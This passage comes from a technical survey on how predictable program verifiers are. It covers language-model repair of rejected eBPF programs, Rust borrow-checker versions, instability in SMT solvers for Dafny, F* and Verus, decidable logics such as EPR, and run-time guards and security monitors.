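| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 billion | 0 of 75 | 8 of 75 |

A second attempt, with information about the first failure, raised Qwen3.6's score to 30 with the raw log and 44 with bpfix. GLM 5.2 reached 47 with the raw log and 52 with bpfix. The raw log is less of a disadvantage when a model can try again, which fits the kernel documentation's advice to load a program to find out whether the verifier accepts it. The three models tested were not the strongest available in 2026, so these scores are not an upper limit on what AI can repair.

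Many of the failures happened after the program had passed the verifier. With the raw log, 31 of the 53 Qwen3.6 programs that loaded then failed a functional test, as did 36 of the 64 from GLM 5.2. Removing the operation that caused a rejection is often enough to make a program pass, so a programmer or model that does not know which fact is missing may remove a useful operation instead of supplying the fact.

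### A rule stated in the source language

Rust's borrow checker also refuses safe programs, but programmers can state its main rule in terms of their own code. It deals with references, which let one part of a program use data that another part owns. At any moment, a piece of data may have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it. No reference may outlive the data. The following sketch breaks the rule:

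```
1   first := a reference to the first item of list
2   append 5 to list
3   print first
```

Appending an item may move the whole list to a larger area of memory. The reference would then point to memory that no longer belongs to the list. A programmer can see the conflict without knowing the compiled instructions, and the compiler's message marks all three lines.

Swapping lines 2 and 3 makes the program safe, because it no longer uses the reference after the list changes. Rust's original checker, from 2012, would still have rejected it, because that checker treated a reference as active until the end of the enclosing block of code. Its replacement, non-lexical lifetimes (NLL), treats a reference as active only as long as the program may still use it, so it accepts the swapped version. Huey (2026), in *Enabling the next iteration of the borrow checker on nightly*, reports that NLL replaced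 the original checker in 2019, except for a mode that helped with error messages and lasted until 2022. The Rust Blog (2022) announced NLL as the default and named a project called Polonius as the next step.

The plan for NLL had covered three common patterns of safe code that the first checker refused. According to the Rust Project's *Highlights from the 2026 goals* (2026), NLL fixed only two of them, because the third would have made the compiler too slow. The remaining pattern looks up a key in a table and adds a default value if the key is missing:

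```
1   look up key in table
2   if found, return a reference to its value
3   if not found, add a default value for key
4   look up key again and return a reference to its value
```

If the lookup succeeds, the function returns a reference into the table, so that reference must stay valid after the function ends. NLL applies this requirement even when the lookup fails and no reference exists, so it still treats the table as borrowed on line 3 and rejects the change. It accepts a version with the same behaviour that first tests only whether the key is present, because the test creates no lasting reference, but this version needs an extra lookup when the key is there.

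*An alias-based formulation of the borrow checker* (Matsakis, 2018) proposed the idea behind Polonius. In NLL, a reference's type records the part of the program in which the reference must remain valid. In the new formulation, it records a set of loans, which are the places in the code where the reference may have been created. An operation is an error if it would break the terms of a loan that some reference still in use may have come from. No such reference exists on line 3 of the table example, so the operation is allowed.

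The prototype passed NLL's tests and accepted some code that NLL refused, but years of attempts failed to make it fast enough for all programs. In *Polonius update*, Rakic and Matsakis (2023) planned a different implementation inside the existing compiler, which they hoped to finish for the 2024 edition of Rust. The result, Polonius Alpha, accepts the table example. The Rust Project describes it as less powerful than hoped but better able to handle large programs.

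Some programs accepted by one version of the checker were refused by a later one. Huey gives the example of a loop that walks along a linked list and moves forward only if some condition holds, which the slow version of Polonius accepts and Polonius Alpha refuses. Huey also mentions programs that Polonius Alpha accepts and the slow version refuses. The new checker always does at least as much work as NLL. Few of the 10,000 most downloaded Rust packages took noticeably longer to compile, but the worst case found outside that group took two to three times as long.

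In August 2026 the Rust team turned on Polonius Alpha in nightly Rust, the version for testing new features, and aimed to include it in stable Rust by the end of the year. It was not yet in stable Rust by early December. The Rust Blog does not list it among the features of version 1.100, released on 12 November, and the latest official release on 2 December was the small update 1.100.1 (This Week in Rust, 2026). On 20 October releases.rs' *Rust Versions* (2026) showed no open request to make Polonius stable, and gave 24 December as the date for version 1.101. Stable Rust still rejects the table example, which nightly Rust accepts. Huey says there are no concrete plans to add features to Polonius once the Alpha version is stable.

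Rust does not meet every requirement for predictability. As with eBPF, only the code defines exactly which programs pass. The Rust Project plans to include a formal description of Polonius Alpha in the language's reference manual, and notes that this would be the first version of the borrow checker with a specification outside the compiler. Rust programmers can still plan most programs using a short approximate rule stated in terms of the language they write. The exact boundary matters to them mainly when they write code like the table example.

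### Simple rules and clever ones

A simple rule excludes more safe programs, but a programmer can apply it without running anything. For example, a programmer could tell that Necula and Lee's ban on backward jumps would exclude a filter with a loop, even one that plainly stopped after eight passes.

The eBPF verifier, by contrast, now accepts many more programs, but programmers have more to keep track of. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it once recognised only addresses formed by adding a constant to a pointer, and it now also recognises a pointer plus a register with known bounds. Programmers used to be able to judge such an addition from the line that contained it. Now the verdict depends on whether the verifier still has a tight enough range for the register when it reaches that line, which depends on the code before it and the instructions the compiler chose.

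With BCF, programmers would also have to predict the solver's behavior. Lim and Han mention a proposal to build the verifier into the compiler, much as Proof-Carrying BPF does with its copy of the verifier, but they doubt that anyone could maintain such a compiler while eBPF changes so quickly.

A more elaborate analysis can also make a verifier easier to predict. NLL requires a more complicated algorithm than Rust's first checker, but its rule is closer to the reason that the code is safe. It treats a reference as active while the program may still use it, whereas the first checker treated a reference as active until the end of the block. A programmer who thinks only about safety will therefore predict NLL's verdict more often. For a designer who wants a predictable verifier, the difficulty comes less from the algorithm than from the number of details programmers need to apply its rule.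 Exceptions are harder to predict. For example, no equally short rule explains why Polonius Alpha rejects the loop over a linked list.

The evidence for this trade-off is indirect. Neither eBPF study asked programmers to predict the verifier's verdicts or compared a simple verifier with a sophisticated one on the same tasks. A direct test would ask programmers which of several designs for the same job they expect to pass, then run the verifier on a finished version of each.

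A verifier can offer some of the predictability of simple rules and some of the flexibility of clever analysis if its developers document a simple set of patterns that will always pass, and let the analysis accept whatever else it can. Cautious programmers could then stay within the documented patterns, while others could write code outside them without knowing whether it would pass. The kernel's compatibility promise covers only programs that have already passed. A new program that reuses a familiar C pattern may still compile to instructions that the verifier rejects.

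## Why solver-based verifiers give unstable verdicts

Instability is a particular problem for verifiers that leave the search for proofs to an SMT solver. The best known are Dafny, maintained by Amazon Web Services; F*, maintained by Microsoft Research; and Verus, which verifies Rust programs. All three let programmers prove much more than memory safety, for instance that a function returns the right answer.

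### From a program to a formula

The programmer writes the code, a statement of what it should do, and its loop invariants. The verifier computes verification conditions from these, much as Necula and Lee's host did, and the solver looks for proofs of them. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Verus function that finds an upper bound for the numbers in a list a. The function starts with ub = 0, goes through the list, and sets ub to a[i] whenever a[i] is larger. The loop invariant is that ub is at least as large as every element seen so far.

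Each of the usual three conditions on an invariant becomes a separate query to the solver. Simplified, the query for the condition that each pass preserves the invariant reads:

```
1   0 ≤ i < length of a
2   for all j: if 0 ≤ j < i, then a[j] ≤ ub
3   new_ub = the larger of a[i] and ub
4   NOT (for all j: if 0 ≤ j < i + 1, then a[j] ≤ new_ub)
```

Line 4 negates the goal, as in BCF's queries, so the goal is proved if the solver answers "unsatisfiable", meaning that the four lines cannot all be true. The argument is short. By line 4, some position k between 0 and i has a[k] > new_ub. If k is less than i, line 2 gives a[k] ≤ ub, which contradicts line 3. If k equals i, line 3 gives a[k] ≤ new_ub, which contradicts line 4.

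### Choosing instances

Line 2 has infinitely many instances, one for each j, and the proof needs only the one for j = k. No algorithm can always find the right instances when queries may combine "for all" with functions and arithmetic, so solvers rely on heuristics.

The usual heuristic attaches a pattern to each "for all" statement, and the solver adds an instance of the statement whenever a term matches its pattern. The pattern for line 2 is a[j]. Line 4 contains a[k], so the solver adds line 2 with j = k.

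A pattern can also keep matching forever. Suppose a query contains "for all x: f(x + 1) > f(x)" with the pattern f(x). The term f(0) leads to an instance containing f(1), which leads to one containing f(2), and so on. Solvers stop such chains at a fixed depth. If the limit is too low, the solver misses an instance it needs and returns "unknown", but with too high a limit it may generate useless instances until it times out. The verifier reports a failed proof in both cases.

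Choosing which instances to try is much harder in real queries. The original version of the four-line example has about 6,000 lines because Verus adds its standard axioms about lists and other data. The order of the statements, the names of the symbols and a random seed can affect which instances the solver tries first, even though none of them changes the query's meaning.

### Five declarations in 120 orders

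Chen and Furia (2018), in *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers*, give a very small example. It is written in Boogie, a language into which Dafny translates programs before it generates queries. Paraphrased, it consists of five declarations:

```
1   h is a function from integers to integers
2   for all x, y: if x > y, then h(x) > y
3   a is a table of integers
4   for all i ≥ 0: a[i] < a[i + 1]
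5   procedure p: given i ≥ 0, return h(a[i + 1]);
    the result must be greater than a[i]
```

The procedure is correct because declaration 4 gives a[i + 1] > a[i], and declaration 2 then gives h(a[i + 1]) > a[i]. According to Boogie's manual, the order of declarations doesn't matter. But Boogie verified the procedure for exactly half of the 120 possible orders, and Chen and Furia found no simple rule that predicted which half.

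They also translated all 120 versions for Why3, another verifier, which proved every one using the same solver, Z3. So Z3 could find the proof, and at least part of the problem was how Boogie wrote its queries. In a wider test, Boogie verified 113 programs in their original form. For 13 of these, it failed on at least one of 100 rewritten versions with the same meaning.

### How common instability is

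Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured instability in 17,043 queries from six finished verification projects. Their tool shuffles a query's statements, renames its symbols, or changes the solver's random seed. They tested 60 variants of each query per method, with a 60-second limit on each variant. Roughly, a query counts as unstable if between 5 and 95 percent of its variants succeed, or if the three methods lead to different classifications.

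With Z3 4.12.1, the newest version at the time, 453 queries were unstable, a little over 2.6 percent.

| Project | Verifier | Queries | Unstable | Share | Also unstable in the project's own Z3 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo | Dafny | 2,054 | 103 | 5.0% | 8 |
| VeriBetrKV, linear types | Dafny | 5,600 | 175 | 3.1% | 22 |
| VeriBetrKV, dynamic frames | Dafny | 5,325 | 155 | 2.9% | 25 |
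| DICE* | F* | 1,536 | 12 | 0.8% | 3 |
| Komodo, reimplemented | Serval | 773 | 4 | 0.5% | 2 |
| vWasm | F* | 1,755 | 4 | 0.2% | 0 |

These shares are small, but a project counts as verified only if every query succeeds. In the Dafny version of Komodo, a security monitor, any of 103 proofs might fail after a harmless change. The figures probably also understate the instability that arises during a project, because developers tend to fix the most troublesome proofs before they publish.

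Only 60 of the 453 queries were also unstable in the Z3 version that the project's developers had used (last column). The developers had adjusted their proofs until that version accepted them, and newer versions behaved differently. Zhou and colleagues tested eight versions released between 2015 and 2023. All three Dafny projects became less stable in newer versions, with a marked drop in stability between version 4.8.5 (June 2019) and version 4.8.8 (May 2020).

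285 queries were stable before that jump and unstable after it. Z3's developers had made 1,453 changes in between, but two of them accounted for 192 of the 285 queries. Each was a few lines long, and both affected how Z3 orders the parts of an "or". Z3's developers had independently traced failures in F* to the same two changes, and they have since released a fix.

When Zhou and colleagues raised the time limit to 150 seconds for two of the Dafny projects, the share of unstable queries stayed about the same. Changing the random seed, the test that Dafny and F* offered their users, missed many unstable queries that shuffling revealed.

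Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, looked beyond these verifiers and ran 60,000 shuffled variants of queries from two kinds of bug-finding tool and from a solver competition. Because success rates depend on the time limit, they counted a query as unstable if the standard deviation of its running times, divided by their mean, was clearly at least 1. Where some variants timed out, they used success rates. Between 0 and 9 percent of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source. Among queries chosen for being hard, the share reached 29 percent for Z3 on queries from one of the bug-finding tools. Harder queries took longer, and their running times also varied more relative to the mean. These shares are not comparable with Mariposa's, because the definition, the time limit and the queries differ.

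### Irrelevant facts

A Dafny or F* query consists of a goal and many axioms describing the language and the other procedures that the code uses. After a successful proof, a solver can list the statements it needed. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2024) found that typical queries needed less than 4 percent of their statements. Cutting 545 unstable queries down to the statements on these lists made 78 percent of the queries stable.

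Irrelevant axioms thus account for most of the instability in this collection, but a solver can list the relevant ones only after it has found a proof. The team's tool, SHAKE, estimates relevance in advance. It starts from the goal and finds the axioms that share a symbol with it, then the axioms that share a symbol with those, and so on. It drops the axioms that are the most steps from the goal. The cut-off distance comes from an earlier successful proof of the same procedure. SHAKE stabilised 30 percent of the unstable queries for Z3 and 41 percent of a different set for the solver cvc5.

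A single axiom often causes the instability. *Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares a variant of the query that succeeds with one that fails, and looks for "for all" statements with far more or far fewer instances in the failed run. It then edits the query, for example by removing such a statement or replacing it with the instances that the successful proof used. These edits cannot make a false goal provable, because any assumption they add already follows from the original query.

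The tool repaired 431 of 615 unstable queries (70 percent), 375 of them with a single edit. In one Verus proof, the definition of an unrelated function in another package caused the instability. The file imported 27 packages, so the programmer had little chance of guessing which definition to hide. The tool repairs only the query, so the programmer still has to make the corresponding change in the source code.

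Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that queries fail in two ways. In the Mariposa collection, runs that quickly ended in "unknown" created a median of 4,587 instances, while runs that timed out created a median of 270,396. Of the 615 unstable queries, 486 failed by timing out.

### A depth that depended on the order of search

In September 2026, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, traced many of the "unknown" answers to the way Z3 measured depth. Terms in the original query have depth 0. A term that first appears in an instance gets the depth of the term that triggered the instance, plus a weight that the verifier assigns to the "for all" statement. Consider a query with a depth limit of 3:

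```
1   for all x: f(x + 1) > f(x)              weight 1
2   for all x: f(f(x)) > f(x + 2) > f(x)    weight 3
3   f(0) > 0
4   f(3) < 0
```

Three uses of line 1 give f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0), which contradicts lines 3 and 4. The third use starts from the term f(2), and the verdict depends on whether Z3 first reaches that term through line 1 or line 2. If Z3 reaches it through two uses of line 1, f(2) has depth 2, and the next instance has depth 3, which is allowed. If Z3 reaches it through line 2, f(2) has depth 3, the next instance would have depth 4, and Z3 returns "unknown".

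The repair gives each term the smallest depth at which the solver has derived it, and lowers that depth if the solver later finds a shorter derivation. Cebeci and colleagues tested it on 55 of the 60 queries that were unstable in both Z3 versions in the Mariposa study, with 100 variants of each. Variants that ended in "unknown" fell from 489 to 29, and queries that gave "unknown" for some variants and a proof for others fell from 27 to 4. Timeouts hardly changed, from 1,813 to 1,779, so about a third of all variants still failed. Z3 has included the repair since version 5.0.

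### A solver with fewer heuristics

Z3 has about 519,000 lines of code and hundreds of settings, so tracing a failure to its cause is slow. Sundance, a solver that Shah and colleagues released specifically for program verification, has 13,612 lines. It leaves out many heuristics and lets users replace its main parts. It also collects all the matches in a round before adding any new instances, so the order in which it adds them doesn't affect that round's matches.

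Sundance proved 90 percent of 4,086 Verus queries that played no part in its development, compared with Z3's 99.8 percent. It did worse on Dafny (74 percent) and F* (57 percent), while Z3 proved 98 percent on each. The comparison favours Z3, because every query came from a project that developers had already verified with Z3. Shah and colleagues have not yet measured whether Sundance is more stable, but they argue that a verifier's developers could maintain their own copy of such a small solver and decide when to change it. When Verus moved from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0, proofs failed in its own library and test suite, and in six projects that rely on it.

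### Is instability inherent?

Researchers disagree about how much of this instability developers can fix. In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou and colleagues present it as a consequence of undecidability, which forces solvers to use incomplete heuristics that small changes can disrupt. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025) accept that solvers need heuristics but conjecture that most of the instability users experience comes from engineering problems that developers can fix.

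Undecidability rules out complete stability. All unsatisfiable queries are logically equivalent, since nothing makes any of them true. Suppose a sound solver always stopped, proved at least one query unsatisfiable, and gave the same verdict on all logically equivalent queries. It would then prove every unsatisfiable query unsatisfiable, and so decide a question that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be undecidable.

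Stability under renaming and reordering is a much weaker requirement, and undecidability does not rule it out. A solver could first put every query into a standard order with standard names, although finding such a form can take a lot of computation. The proof could still fail in that form. One Dafny query succeeded with every random seed until an option that standardises names made it fail with every seed. A standard form also does not prevent instability when a programmer adds an unrelated function, because that changes the query itself.

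The evidence for the conjecture comes from 11 unstable queries that Cebeci and colleagues diagnosed by hand. Six were unstable because of bugs in Z3, which the team fixed, and two because of unsuitable settings. In one of those two, Z3 had to prove the values of several powers of 2, up to the 64th, but Dafny's depth limit let it apply the definition of a power only 32 times in a row. The proof succeeded only if Z3 happened to reuse steps from the smaller powers.

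In the other three cases, Z3 worked as designed but not as verifier developers expected. A two-line query shows how:

```
1   A(0) or B(0)
2   for all x: neither A(x) nor B(x)     pattern A(x)
```

The lines contradict each other, and the term A(0) should trigger the instance that exposes the contradiction. But if Z3 first assumes that B(0) is true, it treats A(0) as irrelevant, because line 1 is already satisfied. Nothing then matches the pattern, and Z3 returns "unknown". When Z3 makes its choices at random, this happens half the time.

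Cebeci and colleagues diagnosed all eleven queries they studied, but they did not choose them systematically. They took cases that had puzzled them, recent bug reports and some of the simpler queries from Mariposa. Each diagnosis took several person-days, so nobody has repeated the work on a large random sample. The later work on depth strengthens the case considerably, since one repair removed nearly all the "unknown" answers from a set of queries that the team had not selected for that purpose. The conjecture has much less support for timeouts, which are the more common failure. The finding about irrelevant axioms is compatible with both views, because extra axioms could expose a bug or give a sound heuristic more chances to go wrong.

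### Staying inside a decidable logic

Developers can also avoid the problem of choosing instances by writing programs and invariants in a decidable logic, one for which an algorithm always finds the answer. The checks on the array program were in such a logic because they used only addition and comparison. The verification tool Ivy, designed for protocols that connect many computers, relies largely on a decidable logic called EPR ("effectively propositional").

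In its basic form, EPR has no functions, and a formula may state "there are some objects such that, for all others, …" but not "for every object there is another such that …". The solver names each object that must exist. The list of names is finite, so the solver can try every "for all" statement on every name. A statement such as "every number has a successor" would keep producing new names, and the search might never end.

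*Paxos Made EPR* (Padon, Losa and colleagues, 2017) uses this logic to verify Paxos, a protocol by which computers agree on a value even if some of them fail, and five of its variants. The usual argument for Paxos is that any two majorities share a member, so they cannot settle on different values. EPR has no way to express counting, and therefore no way to express "more than half". The model instead uses "quorums", with an axiom that any two quorums share a member. This axiom has the form "for all … there is", but it is harmless as long as no other statement leads from members back to new quorums.

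The proof then covers any system of overlapping groups, not just majorities. But the tool no longer checks that majorities overlap, so someone must establish that separately. Developers must also express the invariant in EPR, even if a simpler version exists outside it. This restriction is more predictable than a heuristic because developers can tell from a formula's shape whether it is in EPR.

The two versions of Komodo suggest that decidable logics improve stability. The Serval version uses only a decidable logic and requires a fixed bound on every loop and recursive function. In that version, 0.5 percent of queries were unstable, compared with 5 percent in the Dafny version. The Serval version has fewer features, but excluding the queries for the main missing feature only lowers the Dafny figure to 4.3 percent. The F* project vWasm was even more stable without a decidable logic, but its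 developers achieved this by limiting "for all" statements, choosing patterns by hand and turning off part of the solver.

If a logic is decidable, an algorithm can eventually settle any query in it, but the algorithm may take a long time and its implementation may have bugs. Two of the 11 queries that Cebeci and colleagues diagnosed show these problems. One involved only four 32-bit numbers, yet Z3's running time depended heavily on a constant in a redundant statement until the team changed a setting. The other came from Ivy and was unstable because of a bug in Z3.

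## Run-time checks that make a program certifiable

When a program has no safety proof, or a solver cannot reliably find one, a builder can often change the program so that it needs a much easier proof. Builders usually do this by adding a guard, a run-time check that stops the program just before a violation.

### The guard and its proof

The array program that also searches for a contradiction in T has no safety proof in T, if T is consistent. One extra line, line 2 below, is enough to give it one:

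```
start:  i := 0, n := 0
1:      wait for a number v
2:      if i < 0 or i > 7, stop
3:      B[i] := v
4:      i := i + 1
5:      if i = 8, set i := 0
6:      n := n + 1
7:      if n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, set i := 8
8:      go to 1
```

The claim "at line 3, i is between 0 and 7" is now an invariant by itself. It holds at the start, because the program does not start at line 3. Every step preserves it, because the program can reach line 3 only from line 2, just after the test has found i in range. It rules out a violation, because only line 3 writes to B. In the original array program, the safety claim alone failed the step condition and needed an added fact about line 1. The test makes that fact unnecessary, so the proof doesn't depend on how the rest of the program sets i or assume that T is consistent. If the search found a contradiction, line 7 would set i to 8, and the program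 would stop at line 2 on the next pass.

The same construction works for any program P if a machine can recognise its violations one step in advance. The guarded version, G(P), runs as follows:

```
1   c := the starting state of P
2   if the next step of P from c would be a violation, stop
3   carry out that step and update c
4   if P has finished, stop; otherwise go to 2
```

Only line 3 carries out steps of P, and it always runs directly after a test that has ruled out a violation. This proves Safe(G(P)) without using any facts about P, so a machine can write the proof for any program by filling in the program's text. The proof only requires a theory in which one can verify the test's calculation and extend the argument from one step to any number of steps. Both are possible in the weaker version of Peano arithmetic that allows induction only for Σ₁ formulas.

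*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) uses such a guard to stop programs from writing to a disk's boot sector, modeled as memory cells 0 to 511. Before each step, the guard simulates the program one step ahead. If that step reads input, the guard tries every symbol that might arrive.

### Which behaviours remain available

If P is safe, the test never finds a violation, so G(P) carries out the same steps as P in the same order, only more slowly. But a theory that cannot certify P cannot prove that the steps are the same, because it proves that G(P) is safe and would then also prove that P is safe. The host therefore knows that the guarded program is safe but may not know whether the guard will ever stop it.

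For policies that allow such a guard, every safe program behaves the same, apart from delays, as some certified program, so a weak prover limits only which program texts a builder can certify. No machine can list the safe programs, but a machine can list the guarded ones by wrapping every program text in turn. This is possible because the list also includes guarded versions of unsafe programs, which are safe only because the guard stops them early.

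Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, argues that a gatekeeper screening programs written by an AI assistant can use a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, without needing a verdict on every program. A host that only has to admit guarded programs has such a list.

The tests take time, and the guard may stop the program. Builders cannot always find out in advance whether it will. P is safe exactly if the guard never stops it, so an algorithm that always predicted stops would also decide safety. Hamlen and colleagues prove more generally that if a machine could always decide whether a program and its rewritten version were equivalent, checking programs in advance could enforce every policy that rewriting can.

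### Policies that a guard cannot enforce

The construction assumes that the test can detect a violation one step before it happens, that the policy allows the program to stop, that every relevant event passes through the test, and that the policy permits a delay. Each assumption fails for some ordinary policies.

The assumption about foresight fails for confidentiality. Pérez-Acle considers programs that receive a secret bit and publish a sequence of values. Such a program p is confidential if Out(p, 0) = Out(p, 1), meaning that it publishes the same sequence whichever bit it receives. A guard that monitors one run cannot detect a leak, because a leak depends on what the program would have published with the other bit. A guard that runs two copies side by side, one with each bit, can stop them if they are about to publish different values in the same position. But if one copy has a value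 ready and the other does not, the other may be slow or may never publish another value, and the guard could wait forever to find out which.

A requirement that a program respond conflicts with a guard's ability to stop it. Pérez-Acle states the requirement as ∀n ∃t A(p, n, t), where A(p, n, t) means that p has given a valid answer to input n within t steps. A program that never answers does nothing wrong at any particular step, so the guard has no step to block. If the guard stops the program before it answers, the guard causes the failure to respond.

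Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, discusses a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. A guard can enforce the rule only if it tests every operation that sends a message, and some of these operations may be deep inside the system. The program must also be unable to jump past the test or overwrite the guard's variables.

Run-time checks cannot block some events. Suppose a rule says that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since anyone with a clock can see the violation when it happens, but a check cannot stop time from passing. If the limit counted the program's steps instead of seconds, a check could enforce it by stopping the program, which would also stop the count.

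Delay matters for the policy "stops within a thousand steps". A program that stops after 600 steps satisfies it. With a test before every step, the guarded version needs about 1,200 steps, so it must either exceed the limit or stop before it has finished its work. (A host doesn't need a guard for this policy, because a verifier can settle it in advance.)

### Schneider's monitors

Schneider asked which policies monitors can enforce in general. The monitors in this analysis watch a program's steps and terminate it if it is about to violate the policy. They know nothing about its future steps or its other possible runs. Any policy that they enforce must meet three requirements:

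- A program complies if each of its runs, judged separately, is acceptable.
- If a finite run is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it.
- Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps.

Together, these requirements imply that the policy is a safety property. The converse is false, as the ten-second rule shows.

Schneider describes such policies with security automata, which track what a program has done. The automaton for the rule about messages has two states, "no file read" and "file read". When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to "file read", which has no transition for sending a message. If the program then tries to send one, the monitor terminates it. Some policies need infinitely many states. An example is the rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values, because that sum can grow without limit. Schneider argues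 that the policies of real systems need only a modest amount of memory.

### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen and colleagues took account of what monitors can compute, and compared monitoring with two other methods. Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and must always reach a verdict. A program rewriter R replaces each program M with a program R(M), and must meet two conditions:

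- R(M) satisfies the policy.
- If M already satisfied the policy, R(M) is equivalent to M.

The guard construction meets both conditions if "equivalent" ignores delays.

| Method | Policies it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Those that an algorithm can decide for every program | The program stops within 100 steps |
| Monitoring | Π₁ policies that a rewriter can also enforce | The program never writes to the boot sector |
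| Rewriting | Those for which some R meets both conditions | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

In the last example, a file's existence is secret, but programs can request a list of the files in its directory. A monitor cannot enforce the policy, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. A rewriter can enforce it without determining whether the program reacts to the file, by changing the program so that every list it receives omits the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

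The same idea works for Pérez-Acle's version of confidentiality. A rewriter can change a program so that it always uses 0 in place of the secret bit. If the original was confidential, the rewritten program publishes the same sequence. Even a weak theory can prove that the rewritten program does not leak the secret, because it never reads it. Pérez-Acle proves that no machine can list exactly the confidential programs or exactly the leaking ones. Even so, for every confidential program there is a certifiable one that behaves the same way, apart from differences in timing.

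No rewriter can enforce the policy "the program halts on at least one input" if programs count as equivalent when they halt on the same inputs. Suppose a rewriter R could. For any program M, let M′ be a program that takes a number j and an input x, runs M on x for j steps, halts if M halts in that time, and otherwise loops forever. R(M′) must halt on some pair (j, x), and a search will eventually find one. Run M on x for j steps. If M halts, it satisfies the policy. If it doesn't, M′ loops on a pair on which R(M′) halts, so the two are not equivalent. M′ must then have violated the policy, which means that M halts on no input. R would therefore give an algorithm for deciding whether an arbitrary program halts on at least one input, and no such algorithm exists.

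The comparison also exposed an error in the earlier account of monitors. Mahesh Viswanathan had extended Schneider's requirements so that a monitor must also be able to compute its verdict on any finite run. The extended requirements describe exactly the Π₁ policies, but Hamlen and colleagues found that monitors cannot enforce all of them, for two reasons.

A policy may forbid the monitor's own intervention. For example, a monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce the Π₁ policy "the program never terminates."

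The monitor may also detect a violation too late. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The policy forbids a program to use the resource after this announcement. A monitor can easily detect such a use, but by then another program may have the resource as well. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine at the announcement whether the program could ever use the resource again, which no algorithm can always do. The test at the time of use and the test at the announcement accept exactly the same programs, so the earlier definition did not distinguish between them.

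The corrected class contains only the Π₁ policies that a rewriter can also enforce. Hamlen and colleagues prove that, under suitable definitions of equivalence, a monitor can block every violation of these policies before it happens without disturbing compliant programs.

Proof-carrying code falls into two categories of this classification. A host that checks a program together with its proof performs a static analysis, because the check always finishes. A compiler that produces such proofs and inserts run-time checks where the program might otherwise violate the policy is a rewriter.

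### Holding actions back

Monitors can enforce more policies if they can do more than stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened. Once the series satisfies the policy, the monitor releases all of it, much as a database commits a transaction. This lets monitors enforce some policies that are not safety properties, such as the rule that a program must eventually perform an audit if it does anything.

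The method works if a valid run keeps reaching points where everything so far satisfies the policy. For example, a policy might require a program to eventually release every resource it acquires. If there is only one resource, the monitor can hold back each acquisition until the program releases the resource. But with two resources, a program might always acquire one before releasing the other. It eventually releases each one but always holds at least one, so the monitor would keep holding back a valid run.

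A monitor also cannot hold back an action if the program needs an outside response to it. For instance, it cannot delay an email until it has seen how the program handles the reply. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) therefore sorts actions by how much control a monitor has over them. The monitor may be able to insert and suppress an action (opening a file), only insert it (a delay before a request), only suppress it (sending an email), or only observe it. A monitor can only observe the passing of time in the ten-second rule.

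### Checks in working systems

Practical systems rarely test every step. Usually only certain instructions can cause a violation, so a compiler inserts tests just before those. Many languages compare each array index with the array's length and stop the program or raise an error if the index is out of range. Software fault isolation inserts similar tests into machine code. Some systems stop a program after a fixed number of steps. For memory protection, the processor can do the testing and interrupt the program only when it attempts a forbidden access.

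A prover can reduce the time that the remaining tests take. Schneider describes SASI, a pair of prototypes that merge a security automaton into a program's code and then remove tests that the surrounding code makes unnecessary. Where guards are possible, a better prover therefore makes certified programs faster, with fewer needless tests, but does not give them new behaviours.

Rex, the system by Jia and colleagues for kernel extensions in Rust, relies on the compiler's type rules to exclude most memory errors. These rules cannot prove that a packet access is in bounds, because the packet's length is unknown until it arrives. Rex therefore gives the extension a slice, which combines the packet's address with its length, and the program checks each access against that length.

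The stack, which holds the data of running functions, also needs protection. In the kernel it has a fixed size of four pages, or 16 kilobytes on ordinary PC processors. If an extension has no recursive calls and always names the function it calls, Rex's compiler can add up its stack use in advance. Otherwise the compiler inserts a check before each call. Rex gives extensions a separate stack of eight pages and stops them when they have used more than four. The remaining pages are for kernel functions and for cleaning up after a stop.

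Rex must clean up after stopping an extension, because stopping a program inside the kernel can itself do harm. For example, if the extension held a lock, other parts of the kernel might wait for that lock forever. Rex therefore records such resources as the extension acquires them, and a handler releases them if a check fails. The handler does not run cleanup code written by the extension's author, since that code might be unsafe to run at that point. Rex then removes the extension from the kernel, along with the maps it used and any other extensions that share those maps, because the shared data may be inconsistent.

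Rex also enforces a time limit instead of requiring that an extension eventually stop. A timer on each processor core fires at intervals equal to the limit. If an extension has exceeded the limit when the timer fires, Rex redirects it to the same handler, or waits for a kernel function to return if the extension is in the middle of one. An extension that starts just after a check can therefore run for almost twice the limit. The timer cannot interrupt extensions that run inside hardware interrupts, so Rex is not intended for those.

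Jia and colleagues compared Rex with eBPF, which does more of its checking before the program runs:

| Test | eBPF | Rex |
|---|---|---|
| Running an empty extension | 42.1 ns | 42.6 ns |
| Acquiring and releasing a lock | 130.4 ns | 183.1 ns |
| Requests per second handled by BMC on eight cores | 1.92 million | 1.98 million |

The difference for the empty extension is much smaller than the variation between runs. Recording the lock and tracking the extension's state add about 50 nanoseconds. A map lookup in Rex takes 2 to 4 nanoseconds longer than an ordinary one in eBPF, and eBPF can make its lookups slightly faster still. Recursive calls with stack checks were about three times as fast as the equivalent chain of eBPF programs, but eBPF has to run its own check at each link and fetch the call depth from a map.

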